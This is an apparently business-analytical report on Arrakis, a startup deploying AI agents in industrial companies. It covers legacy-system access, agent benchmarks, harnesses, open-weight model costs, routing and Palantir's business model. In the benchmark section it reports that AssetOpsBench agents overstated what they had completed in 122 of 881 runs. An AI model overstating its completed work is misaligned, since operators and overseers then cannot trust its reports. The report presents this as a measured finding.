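### Getting into old software

An API is usually the best way into a business system, because the system's own checks still apply. If a legacy system has no usable API, engineers can read from its database or from files it exports each night, though those files may be a day out of date. Writing directly to the database is riskier because it can bypass the checks that stop staff from making errors such as entering an order without a supplier. Alternatively, the agent can use the screen as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms.

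Using the screen tends to work less well and cost more. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, gave agents 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system. Claude Opus 4.7 had five attempts at each task:

| How the agent used Odoo | Tasks solved at least once | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that called the API | 60.7% | $5.37 |
| Through a web browser | 44.3% | $76.88 |
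| With screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 38.3% | $32.71 |

The three set-ups also differed in the other tools they gave the agent, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. Newer models are better at using screens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Working through the screen is therefore becoming a more realistic, though still slow, way for agents to use old software.

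Engineers also have to decide what the agent may do once it is connected. Read access lets it look up an order, while write access lets it change the order. A mistake by a read-only agent does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with write access can send money or goods to the wrong place before anyone notices. NVIDIA's design has separate permissions for actions such as changing stock records and approving safety measures, and grants them based on the user's role.

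Mistakes can do more damage in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Staff can usually reverse a wrong entry in an ERP system, but not the damage from an overheated furnace. Old plant equipment also often has little protection against intruders, which is another reason for caution. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that most agents in industrial plants still only monitor conditions and alert people. They work for a company that builds industrial control systems, so they probably know such plants well, but they cite no survey. They describe an agent that detects that a machine's failures depend on how often it runs rather than on elapsed time, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule. An operator reviews the evidence and decides whether to make the change.

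Arrakis can avoid most of this at first by starting at headquarters. Its promise of results within weeks is also most plausible for an agent that reads from several office systems and writes to only one place, such as a spreadsheet.

### The shipping company's spreadsheet

The shipping project Quintanilla described to Kahn seems to fit that pattern. The customer saw its cash flow only once a month and wanted to see it every day. Arrakis's engineers rebuilt the spreadsheet the customer's operators already used and had AI fill in the data. As the operators make corrections, Quintanilla said, the system "learns and starts to codify the knowledge of those operators".

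Daily figures could be valuable to a shipping company, which may pay for fuel, crew and port services weeks before a customer pays for the voyage. If a large payment due on the 3rd doesn't arrive, a company with monthly figures may not notice until the 30th. With daily figures, it can contact the customer straight away or arrange a loan on better terms. Quintanilla did not say which records the AI uses, but a cash report would normally need bank statements, invoices and expected payment dates.

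The spreadsheet was a sensible place to start because the operators knew what it should look like and had a good chance of spotting errors. An AI that fills in a spreadsheet also does not need permission to make payments, but its mistakes can still do harm. If it counts an invoice twice, the company may commit money that it does not have.

Daily reports also need more checking. Suppose the spreadsheet has 300 entries and the AI gets 98% of them right. The operators don't know which six are wrong, and if they have to check all 300 every working day, they will do about 21 times as much checking as for one monthly report. The project saves labour only if the system can flag doubtful entries or if errors become rare enough to ignore.

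Kahn reported what the customer wanted but not whether Arrakis delivered it. Arrakis says in its press release that customers now have "real-time visibility" into financial processes that used to be manual, a claim that may refer to this project. Neither source covers how accurate the spreadsheet is or how many hours it saves.

### What can a system learn from a correction?

Suppose the AI predicts that a customer will pay on 1 June, the due date on the invoice, and an operator changes the date to 20 June. The operator may have done this because the customer always pays late, or because the customer is disputing this one invoice. The system cannot tell which from the new date alone, so it may learn the wrong lesson unless it asks the operator.

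One way to reuse the correction is to store a rule that adds 19 days to this customer's due dates. Staff can read the rule, test it on old invoices and delete it if it proves wrong. But the rule will give wrong dates if the delay was a one-off or the customer starts paying on time. After a few hundred corrections, some rules are also likely to conflict.

The system can also save the correction as an example and show it to the model when a similar invoice comes up. Nobody has to write a rule, and the model can account for differences between the cases. The weak point is the search, which may retrieve an invoice that looks similar but is irrelevant, or miss the example that matters. If the operator's correction was wrong, the model may repeat the mistake.

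Further training, by contrast, requires a large set of corrections, which engineers use to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This can capture patterns that nobody could write down as a rule. However, it can make the model worse at other tasks, and engineers cannot simply remove the effect of one bad correction afterwards.

De Rycker writes that Arrakis has a team that "tunes models on each company's operational corpus", which sounds like further training. It is not publicly known whether the shipping company's corrections go into that training. Quintanilla's word "codify" could equally mean storing them as rules. The difference matters because Arrakis promises customers that they can switch models. Arrakis could reuse rules and saved examples with a new model, but it would have to repeat the training.

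NVIDIA's design returns corrected documents to the searchable store and also uses them to adjust the thresholds that determine which documents need human review. This should reduce the review workload over time, but it could also let more errors through if a run of easy documents makes the system look more reliable than it is. Whatever the method, engineers can guard against harmful changes by testing each one on past cases with known answers.

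### What does a 90% cut in procurement time mean?

Arrakis says its agents have reduced "procurement cycle times by 90%". The press release reports this result for customers in general, De Rycker for customers listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and The Next Web for a single client. None of them says how long the cycle took before, or where it starts and ends.

A procurement cycle can run from the moment an employee asks for something to the moment the company sends the order, receives the goods or pays the bill. Suppose a purchase takes 80 days, of which internal approval takes 20 and the supplier's delivery takes 60. An agent cuts approval to two days. Approval is now 90% faster, but the whole purchase takes 62 days instead of 80:

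(80 − 62) ÷ 80 = 22.5%.

To make the whole purchase 90% faster, the company would need to receive the goods within eight days. An agent can chase suppliers and find quicker ones, but it cannot manufacture or transport the goods. The 90% claim is quite plausible for internal paperwork but hard to believe for complete purchases, unless the supplier had the goods in stock.

Saving 18 days can still be worth a lot, especially if a ship is waiting for a spare part. But a customer would need to know which purchases Arrakis compared. If the agents handled repeat orders from approved suppliers while staff kept the difficult ones, the agents' average would look good even if they had saved no time. A few requests that sat in somebody's inbox for months could also inflate the old average.

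Some of the time saved may not come from the agents. Much of an approval process is spent waiting, and a company can shorten the wait by requiring one fewer signature, which projects like this often give it a reason to do. To show that the agents were responsible, Arrakis could publish the median time for similar purchases before and after companies adopted them, along with the number of purchases and the share with errors. Arrakis was less than seven months old when it made the claim, so it can't have had much time to collect such data, particularly for purchases with long delivery times.

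### Why long tasks fail

The order for pump seals could easily take an agent 20 steps, so even rare errors add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of such orders without a mistake, and one that gets 95% right completes only 36%.

Checks and retries can improve these odds a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and gives the agent one more try. The chance of getting a step right is then

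*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 × *p*,

where *p* is the chance of getting it right first time. For *p* = 95% this gives 98.8%.

| Right first time, per step | 20 steps without checks | 20 steps with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

The less reliable agent with checks does almost as well as the more reliable one without them. Most of the remaining failures come from errors that the checks miss, so improving the checks helps more than adding a third or fourth attempt.

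Real errors don't follow the calculation exactly. An agent that matches an email to the wrong supplier will probably make the same mistake when it retries. But errors often cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the easy tasks are free of mistakes than the calculation suggests. Retrying is safe only while the agent is reading or planning. Once it has sent an order, retrying can create a duplicate, so checks and human approval belong before that step.

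The check works best when it does not depend on the same model's judgement. Code can confirm that a delivery date meets a deadline, and a person can confirm that the order makes sense. Models are less dependable judges of their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

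### How agents do in tests

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on industrial maintenance. The team, mostly from IBM, wrote 141 tasks about a data centre's cooling equipment and supplied 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. In one task, a user asks how much energy a chiller will use in a certain week. The agent should reply that it cannot tell, because the chiller was not running in the days before. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the previous result. When agents had to plan every step in advance, GPT-4.1 completed 38%, and no model completed more than 46%.

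In 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed. Many agents also failed to ask for clarification when they needed it. Allowing them to ask raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 59% to 66%. That model also graded the answers, including its own, though its grades agreed substantially with those of human experts on a sample of 40 tasks.

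The agents' performance varied widely by equipment. They were almost perfect on 42 tasks from a system already in production, but completed only 26.7% of tasks about faulty compressors on metro trains. This is encouraging for a supplier like Arrakis, which can choose a narrow task and adapt its agents to it. It also means that a customer who sees agents succeed in one department has little evidence of how they will do in the next.

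The same model can perform much better when it has better access to data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, used 139 of the same tasks but linked the records in a graph, a database that stores connections such as which sensor belongs to which machine. The model wrote a query for the database to run instead of counting and comparing records itself. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database, so they had a reason to want this result. But with the graph, two newer models scored about the same as GPT-4, which suggests that the data made more difference than the choice of model.

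AI agents can struggle to find the right data. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks involving equipment such as aircraft engines and batteries, including predicting how long a part would last. The agents had 39 specialised tools, and the best set-up solved 80.8% of the tasks. It failed mostly because it used tools in the wrong order or stopped too early, and seldom because a tool could not process its request. When the agents had to find the relevant dataset themselves, their success rate fell by 21.3 percentage points. In a real company, they would often have to do this unless engineers had already done it for them.

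The Odoo tasks are the closest to Arrakis's procurement work. Across ten combinations of model and interface, Rana and Ivanov's agents obeyed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. These averages include some weak combinations. Agents that used the API solved 70.5% of easy tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 22.3% of hard ones. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is generous, because a company must know which attempt to trust.

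When the agents obeyed every rule, their plans scored 93.4 out of 100 on average for cost and similar goals. Their main weakness was breaking explicit rules, such as deadlines and limits on order size. Ordinary code in a harness can catch many of these errors before the agent places an order, but someone has to find the rules first. Rana and Ivanov left some of them in notes inside Odoo, as a real company might.

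An agent that does well in a trial may not do as well on unfamiliar equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a competition in which teams improved agents on one set of maintenance tasks and then faced hidden tasks on equipment that was new to them. Among the 13 teams in the part of the contest that involved carrying out plans, the average score barely changed, but teams' scores on the known tasks did not correlate significantly with their scores on the hidden ones (−0.13). Thirteen teams are too few to rule out a moderate link, and all of them had to use Llama 3 70B, an old model. Still, a manufacturer that picks a supplier after one short trial may be rewarding luck. The strongest teams added better checks and ways to recover from errors rather than building a new kind of agent.

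Most of these tests used models that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so today's agents would probably score higher. The latest results on office work suggest they would still need supervision. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

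Hong reported that in the November test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Purchasing is very different from research, and more of it is routine, but if an agent does 82% of a job well, a person still has to find and fix the rest.

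Staying reliable over a whole day is harder still, and some models do it much better than others. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), which includes a simulation of managing stock when information arrives late, tested nine kinds of agent with four models and found none that was reliable across all its business tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. A customer that swaps one model for another could end up with a much worse agent, unless the harness compensates.

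## Can cheaper open-weight models do the work as well?

Arrakis usually builds a customer's first agents with models from OpenAI or Anthropic, then moves them to open-weight models (often called open-source in news reports), which a company can download and run on its own computers. Quintanilla told Kahn that Arrakis wraps these models in a "fat harness", which he claimed improves quality two- to four-fold and cuts token costs by roughly 70%. Suppliers charge for the use of a model by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

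At current prices, a 70% saving is easy to reach. The quality claim is harder to judge, because Kahn's article gives neither a measure of quality nor a starting point.

### How the move works

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent, which reads suppliers' emails about late deliveries, runs for two months on an expensive closed model, one that only its maker can run or license. In that time the harness logs 2,000 cases, including what the buyer did with each proposal. The buyers' approvals and corrections show which proposals were right, but a buyer in a hurry will have approved some bad ones, so an engineer should recheck a sample.

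The engineers set aside 500 of these cases as a test set and use them for nothing else. Besides typical emails, the set needs rare, costly cases, such as a supplier about to go bankrupt, and cases where the agent should ask a person because the records don't contain the answer. Without those, a model that guesses can score as well as a careful one.

A small test set can easily miss a real difference between two systems. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculated that a test on 45 programming tasks has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. With 445 tasks, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

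Next, the engineers try several open-weight models on the test set. If none is good enough, they can train one further on the remaining 1,500 cases. Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, called distillation, can pass on the larger model's mistakes, and the larger model's supplier may restrict it by contract. The cases that buyers corrected are therefore especially valuable.

The old and new systems then run side by side on live emails, but only the old one can act. This can expose problems that didn't come up in the recorded cases, such as a new supplier writing in Polish. If the new system does well, it takes over a small share of the work and then the rest. The old model remains as a fallback for outages and cases that fail a check. Engineers have to keep testing the fallback too, because instructions rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one.

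Salesforce says it made a similar move. Its Agentforce product used to run entirely on one rented model, and the token bill grew in line with traffic. The company split the work into separate tasks and tuned open-source models for them. It says these models now run a growing share of the system and are already cutting costs. Salesforce is promoting its own product, and it has far more engineers than a startup of 15 people.

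### What can a harness add?

Arrakis has not explained what makes its harness "fat". Presumably the harness does more of the work outside the model, so the model has fewer chances to make mistakes. It might find the right records before the model starts, give the model detailed instructions for each type of task and use ordinary code to check the result.

Researchers can measure a harness's effect by changing it while keeping the model fixed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

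*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer models in four harnesses that work with any of them. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 11.1% in two of the harnesses and 28.6% in the best one. Kimi often sent an editing command without the text to insert. One harness, OpenHands, stops a run after several identical failures, and it stopped 48 runs because of this mistake. The harness that suited Kimi best, openJiuwen, asked a model to continue if it reached its output limit mid-answer. It did this 100 times, and 48 of those runs went on to score above zero.

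*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports an experiment on banking conduct rules, a task closer to office work. The model Qwen3.8 Flash Next handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's policy, and 93.6% in a harness that included a reviewer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the choice of harness made no significant difference.

| Model and test | Worst harness | Best harness | Success multiplied by | Errors divided by |
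|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% | 60.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench 4 | 11.1% | 28.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next, banking rules | 82.1% | 93.6% | 1.1 | 2.8 |

(The first row compares only two harnesses.)

Some of these differences are probably luck, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han allowed for this by rerunning the same model in the same harness. On 45 hard programming tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. None of their three harnesses was consistently best. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model but beat one of those harnesses by 14 points with another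 model.

Those were general-purpose programming tools. A harness for one company's purchasing department may add more, because it can supply information that the model would otherwise have to find. In the industrial maintenance test described earlier, linking the records in a graph database halved GPT-4's errors. That result seems the best argument for a fat harness, but such gains depend on engineers organising each customer's data.

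Arrakis would benefit if a good harness helped weak models the most, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. It found that weaker models' results varied more between harnesses on one measure of success, but found no such pattern in the share of tasks that earned full marks. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models gained more in quality from a harness made by the AI company Writer, though it tested only six models on 22 tasks. If that holds more widely, a better harness would widen the gap between cheap and expensive models.

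### Two to four times better than what?

Accuracy of 80% cannot double, but raising it to 95% cuts errors fourfold, from 20% to 5%. The banking test shows that changing the harness can cut errors nearly threefold with the right model. On very hard tasks, the success rate can double, as Kimi's did, but a system that still fails 71% of the time is of little use in purchasing.

Quintanilla may also have meant quality per dollar. If quality stays the same and costs fall by 70%, each dollar buys

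1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3

times as much quality, which is within his range. In that case, his two figures would describe the same saving. Ali and colleagues report a gain of this kind. The new harness cut the cost per task by 41% and raised the quality score only from 0.78 to 0.81, but quality per dollar rose by 82%.

An open-weight model may make a quarter as many errors in a good harness as it does without one, and still be no better than the OpenAI or Anthropic system it replaces. A fair test would compare the open and closed models in that same harness.

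### How far behind are open-weight models?

On ordinary office tasks the gap is small, and on hard technical ones it is still wide. The three test sets used by Li and colleagues show both. These are the best scores that any tested harness produced:

| Test set | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench, general computer tasks | Claude Opus 5, 68.9% | Kimi K3, 64.4% | 4.5 |
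| ALE-CLI, professional work | GPT-6 Astra, 58.5% | Kimi K3, 54.9% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, hard command-line tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 60.3% | GLM-5.3, 42.9% | 17.5 |

The gap is smallest on the professional tasks, which are the closest to Arrakis's work. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

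For easier tasks, the best model may be unnecessary. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 workplace tasks, but nine models from five suppliers completed more than 80%. Among the models that were good value, the cheapest all had open weights. Arize and Fireworks, which both sell products in this market, ran ten models on 40 command-line tasks and found that whether a model was open or closed did not predict its cost or ability. The hardest tasks still needed one of the leading models.

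Models small enough to run cheaply on a company's own machines are further behind. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own servers, and it passed 70% to 79% of 445 ordinary programming tasks, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of a slightly smaller set. Programming is harder than reading delivery emails, so Qwen may be good enough for Arrakis's customers, but they can only find out by testing it on their own cases.

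### Where a 70% saving could come from

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 to complete a task. Agents read far more than they write because the harness resends the earlier steps to the model at each new step. The table uses standard prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic, the cost-management company CloudZero and the French AI company Mistral. The price for GLM, a Chinese model, comes from Mistral's *Pricing* because Mistral also hosts it.

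| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | $0.09 |

Moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to Mistral Large 4 saves 70%, and moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to GLM-5.2 saves within a percentage point of that. Savings this large don't require a special harness or an open-weight model, since moving from OpenAI's Astra to its Sol saves 75%. These figures don't show whether the cheaper model does the work well enough.

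Suppliers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed. Moving from Sol to Mistral Large 4 saves 70% without caching and about 73% if 90% of the input is cached, so caching hardly changes the comparison. The number of tokens matters more. If Mistral Large 4 needs twice as many to finish the task, the saving without caching drops to 39%.

A harness that sends more tokens with each step could increase that number. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that, with one model, a solved task cost three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With another model, though, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three because it took so many more steps. A harness designed to save tokens could help Arrakis reach its figure with a smaller price cut, since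 halving the price and using 40% fewer tokens also saves 70%.

Control over where data is processed can cost extra. Mistral includes it in an enterprise service that is available for some models at 75% above list price. OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing. If Mistral's service covers Mistral Large 4, the saving over Sol falls to 52%.

### Sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

A company can use several models and have software, called a router, send each request to the cheapest one likely to handle it well. Arrakis promises "the right model for the right task". Quintanilla quoted a Swiss executive who had been told to use Copilot, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and wanted someone to "route me to the best provider". The executive seems to have meant choosing a supplier, which a company might do once a year, whereas a router chooses a model many times a day.

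If a share *s* of tasks goes to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one, the average cost is

*s* × expensive + (1 − *s*) × cheap.

With GPT-6.2 Astra at $1.20 per task and Mistral Large 4 at $0.09, Arrakis could send 24% of tasks to Astra and the rest to Mistral, and save 70% compared with using Astra for everything. But the hard tasks sent to Astra would tend to be longer. If they used three times as many tokens per task as the rest, the saving would be 47%.

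The router also has to identify the hard tasks. In an example from *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), a cheap model is right 90% of the time and an expensive one 99%. A router that cannot predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong must send 89% of all requests to the expensive model to reach 98% accuracy. Even if the cheap model costs a twenty-fifth as much, the company saves only about 11%.

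Early routers such as FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) dealt with single questions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods and found that the best one matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several, including a commercial router from OpenRouter, did worse than using the best single model. The paper also found that much of the benefit may come from distinguishing broad categories, such as mathematics and programming. That would suit an industrial company, which usually knows whether a request concerns an invoice or a contract dispute before any model reads it.

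Newer methods choose a model for each step of an agent's work. *AgentRouter* (2026) reports costs 72% lower than using a leading model throughout, while keeping 97.3% of the quality. That saving is very close to what Arrakis claims, although the tasks were planning, programming, research and data analysis. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that a perfect router could save more, cutting costs by 85% while matching the quality of the best single model.

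A system can keep most of the quality and still make many more errors. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that when a system keeps 95% of a 99% accuracy score, its error rate rises from 1% to nearly 6%. The extra errors may also fall mostly on one kind of request, such as emails in a less common language, and the average accuracy would not show this.

### When does the switch pay?

The cheaper model has to save enough to cover the work of switching. Assume that the move takes one engineer three months, at $250,000 a year, and that the customer wants the money back within a year. That comes to $5,200 a month. Regular testing and upkeep might take another tenth of an engineer's time, or $2,100 a month. With a 70% saving, the switch pays once the old token bill exceeds

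$7,300 ÷ 0.7 = $10,400 a month.

At Sol's $0.30 per task, that means about 35,000 tasks a month. An agent that handles 100 late deliveries every working day would cost $630 a month, so switching it would save about $440 a month, which is less than the switch would cost. Customers with many agents, or with agents that run on Astra, reach the threshold much sooner. Arrakis can lower the threshold by reusing its harness and tests for several customers.

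These figures assume that Mistral or another company hosts the model and includes the hosting cost in its token price. A customer that runs the model itself pays for servers instead of tokens. Assuming, for illustration, that servers and the staff to maintain them cost $20,000 a month, the old monthly bill would have to exceed $27,300 for the switch to save money. The servers cost the same when the agents are idle, so running the model in-house makes more sense for steady, heavy use.

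The cost of mistakes can easily exceed the savings from a cheaper model. Moving from Sol to Mistral Large 4 saves 21 cents per task. If each extra failure takes a buyer five minutes to fix at $40 an hour, it costs $3.33, so just over six extra failures per 100 tasks cancel the savings. A wrong order that reaches a supplier costs much more. For an industrial company with a modest token bill, a cheaper model is therefore worth using only if it is almost as reliable as the one it replaces.

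### What the customer controls

Control may matter more than price to some of these customers. Arrakis says that customers keep ownership of their data and intellectual property, and that it never uses them for "third-party model training". That promise is useful, but other companies may still see or store the data. When an agent runs on a hosted OpenAI or Anthropic model, the harness has to send that company any data the model processes. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers can arrange zero retention. The customer's contract needs to cover storage, access and deletion as well as training.

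Open-weight models are most clearly useful to a company that wants a model trained further on its own records, a process called fine-tuning. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and existing customers can use their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. A company that tunes an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as it has a licence and suitable computers.

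Being able to switch suppliers also protects a company against interruptions. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable includes an apology for a period when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable and a later notice that access had returned. An agent with a tested fallback model could have kept working during that period, though perhaps less well.

But a customer that stops relying on a model supplier can become dependent on Arrakis instead. Liu and Han cite research by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models tuned on work from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A customer that leaves Arrakis may therefore need the harness, the test set and the recorded corrections as well as the model. Arrakis's public promises cover the customer's data and intellectual property, but do not specify whether a departing customer can take the harness.

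If a company runs a model on its own machines, its prompts can stay on its network, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without warning. The company also has to protect the servers and install updates. Running the model locally doesn't stop an employee from misusing the agent, or the agent from emailing a confidential price to the wrong supplier. Customers can examine open weights, which Mistral describes as being able to "see inside a model", but the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can inspect as reliably as ordinary program code. If the customer rents the servers, it also has to trust the hosting company.

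### Chinese models

Arrakis uses Chinese models only if the customer permits it. A customer who refuses gives up some of the best options, since the leading open-weight models in Li and colleagues' comparison were all Chinese, as were the cheap, good-value ones in *WorkBench Revisited*. With Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, that customer gives up less. It has open weights, costs half as much per token as GLM-5.2 and, according to Mistral, leads open-weight models in manufacturing.

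A company can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first* reports that Mistral offers GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, with the same regional controls and service commitments as its own models. This addresses where the data goes, but the model may still have hidden flaws or biases from its training. Customers can find some of these by testing the model on their own work, but they cannot rule them out.

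Government restrictions threaten future Chinese models more than the ones companies have already downloaded. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cannot disable existing copies, but such controls could delay later versions or discourage Chinese companies from publishing them. American limits on advanced chip exports could also delay later versions by making them harder to train. A customer that relies on GLM could then be left with an ageing model while closed models improve.

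Western rules could affect existing copies more directly. If a government barred its suppliers from using Chinese models, an aerospace manufacturer with defence contracts might have to replace one at short notice. A model-agnostic system would make this easier, but the manufacturer would still have to test the new model and repeat any training on its own records. Such a customer may save money by ruling out Chinese models from the start.

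## Can on-site engineers and performance fees support the business?

Arrakis sells in small steps, starting with a project at the customer's headquarters that has to prove the work pays before Arrakis moves to field operations. In his interview with Kahn, Quintanilla contrasted this with the sweeping transformation projects that consultants sell. He said chief executives are tired of suppliers who won't commit to short deadlines.

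About half of Arrakis's usual fee depends on hitting a performance target. In its press release, Arrakis (2026) says only that "a significant proportion" does. According to an undated description of the company on the website of F4 Fund, a venture firm, customers "only pay for the value our Agents deliver", which would mean Arrakis earns nothing from a failed project. Half is the best figure to use because it is the most specific and comes from the chief executive.

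A small first project limits what either side can lose. It also brings in little money, so Arrakis depends on customers buying more work afterward.

Arrakis has had its "best traction" so far with family-controlled businesses, whose owners can take a long view and order a project themselves. Quintanilla told Kahn that he can also build relationships with them that go beyond a single sale. According to The Next Web, such companies tend to buy faster than listed ones with layers of approval. An owner can also settle an argument about a missed target in one conversation. But Arrakis has only five customers, so "best traction" may describe two or three companies. A project that depends on one owner's enthusiasm is also at risk if that owner retires or sells the business.

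### What a forward-deployed engineer does

Jack & Jill's advert for Arrakis describes an on-site engineer who maps the customer's work, installs the software and keeps changing it in response to feedback from plant managers and traders. The engineer then reports what they learned to Arrakis's platform team, which can use it to shape the product for the next customer. The job also includes defining the company's "deployment doctrine", which suggests that Arrakis had not yet settled on a method at the time of the advert.

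The term "forward-deployed engineer" comes from the military's "forward-deployed forces". According to Frontier AI's *The rise of AI forward deployed engineers*, Palantir popularised it in the late 2000s, when much of its work was for defence contractors and government agencies. Consultants had worked on customers' premises long before that, but Palantir added a software platform that its engineers could fit to each customer and improve as they went.

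Fitting the software to each customer is the expensive part. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) compares it to ordinary data science work, which needs people and produces little that can be reused for other customers. The post concludes that Palantir could become profitable only if that cost fell a lot.

### How Palantir's losses became profits

Palantir was still losing heavily in 2019, 16 years after it was founded. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus it published before listing its shares, shows an operating loss of $576 million that year on revenue of $743 million.

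Palantir expected to lose money on each customer at first. Its engineers worked on a pilot, then put in more time as the customer found new uses for the software. Once the software was established, it needed fewer engineers, and the customer kept paying. Palantir called these phases acquire, expand and scale.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, hides much of this. Palantir counted the cost of pilots as sales and marketing, which gross margin leaves out. Its contribution margin subtracts sales and marketing too, though it excludes pay in shares. The prospectus gives the figures needed to work it out:

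| | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 72% | 67% | 72% |
| Contribution margin | 14% | 21% | 48% |
| Operating loss, as a share of revenue | 105% | 78% | 35% |

Palantir's gross margin was already similar to a software company's in 2018, but its operating loss that year was larger than its revenue. An investor in Arrakis would therefore want to know where the company records the cost of its first projects.

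Palantir credited the improvement to higher revenue and to needing less time and fewer engineers for each installation. The average time to install the software and start work had fallen to 14 days, less than a fifth of what it was a year earlier. Customers it already had at the end of 2019 accounted for 91% of revenue growth in the first half of 2020. Lower travel spending during the pandemic also helped a little. Matt Turck's *Quick S-1 Teardown* interpreted the prospectus as showing a services company turning into a software company, perhaps in preparation for the listing.

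The change lasted. Palantir made its first annual profit in 2023, and its accounts for 2024 show a gross margin of 80% and an operating profit of 11% of revenue. Revenue rose 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its 20 largest customers paid an average of $24.8 million in 2019. They now pay an average of $146 million a year, according to the transcript in *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (6ix, 2026).

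The method can produce a very profitable company, but Palantir needed 20 years and very patient investors, and Arrakis probably has money for two or three years.

### Software company or consulting firm?

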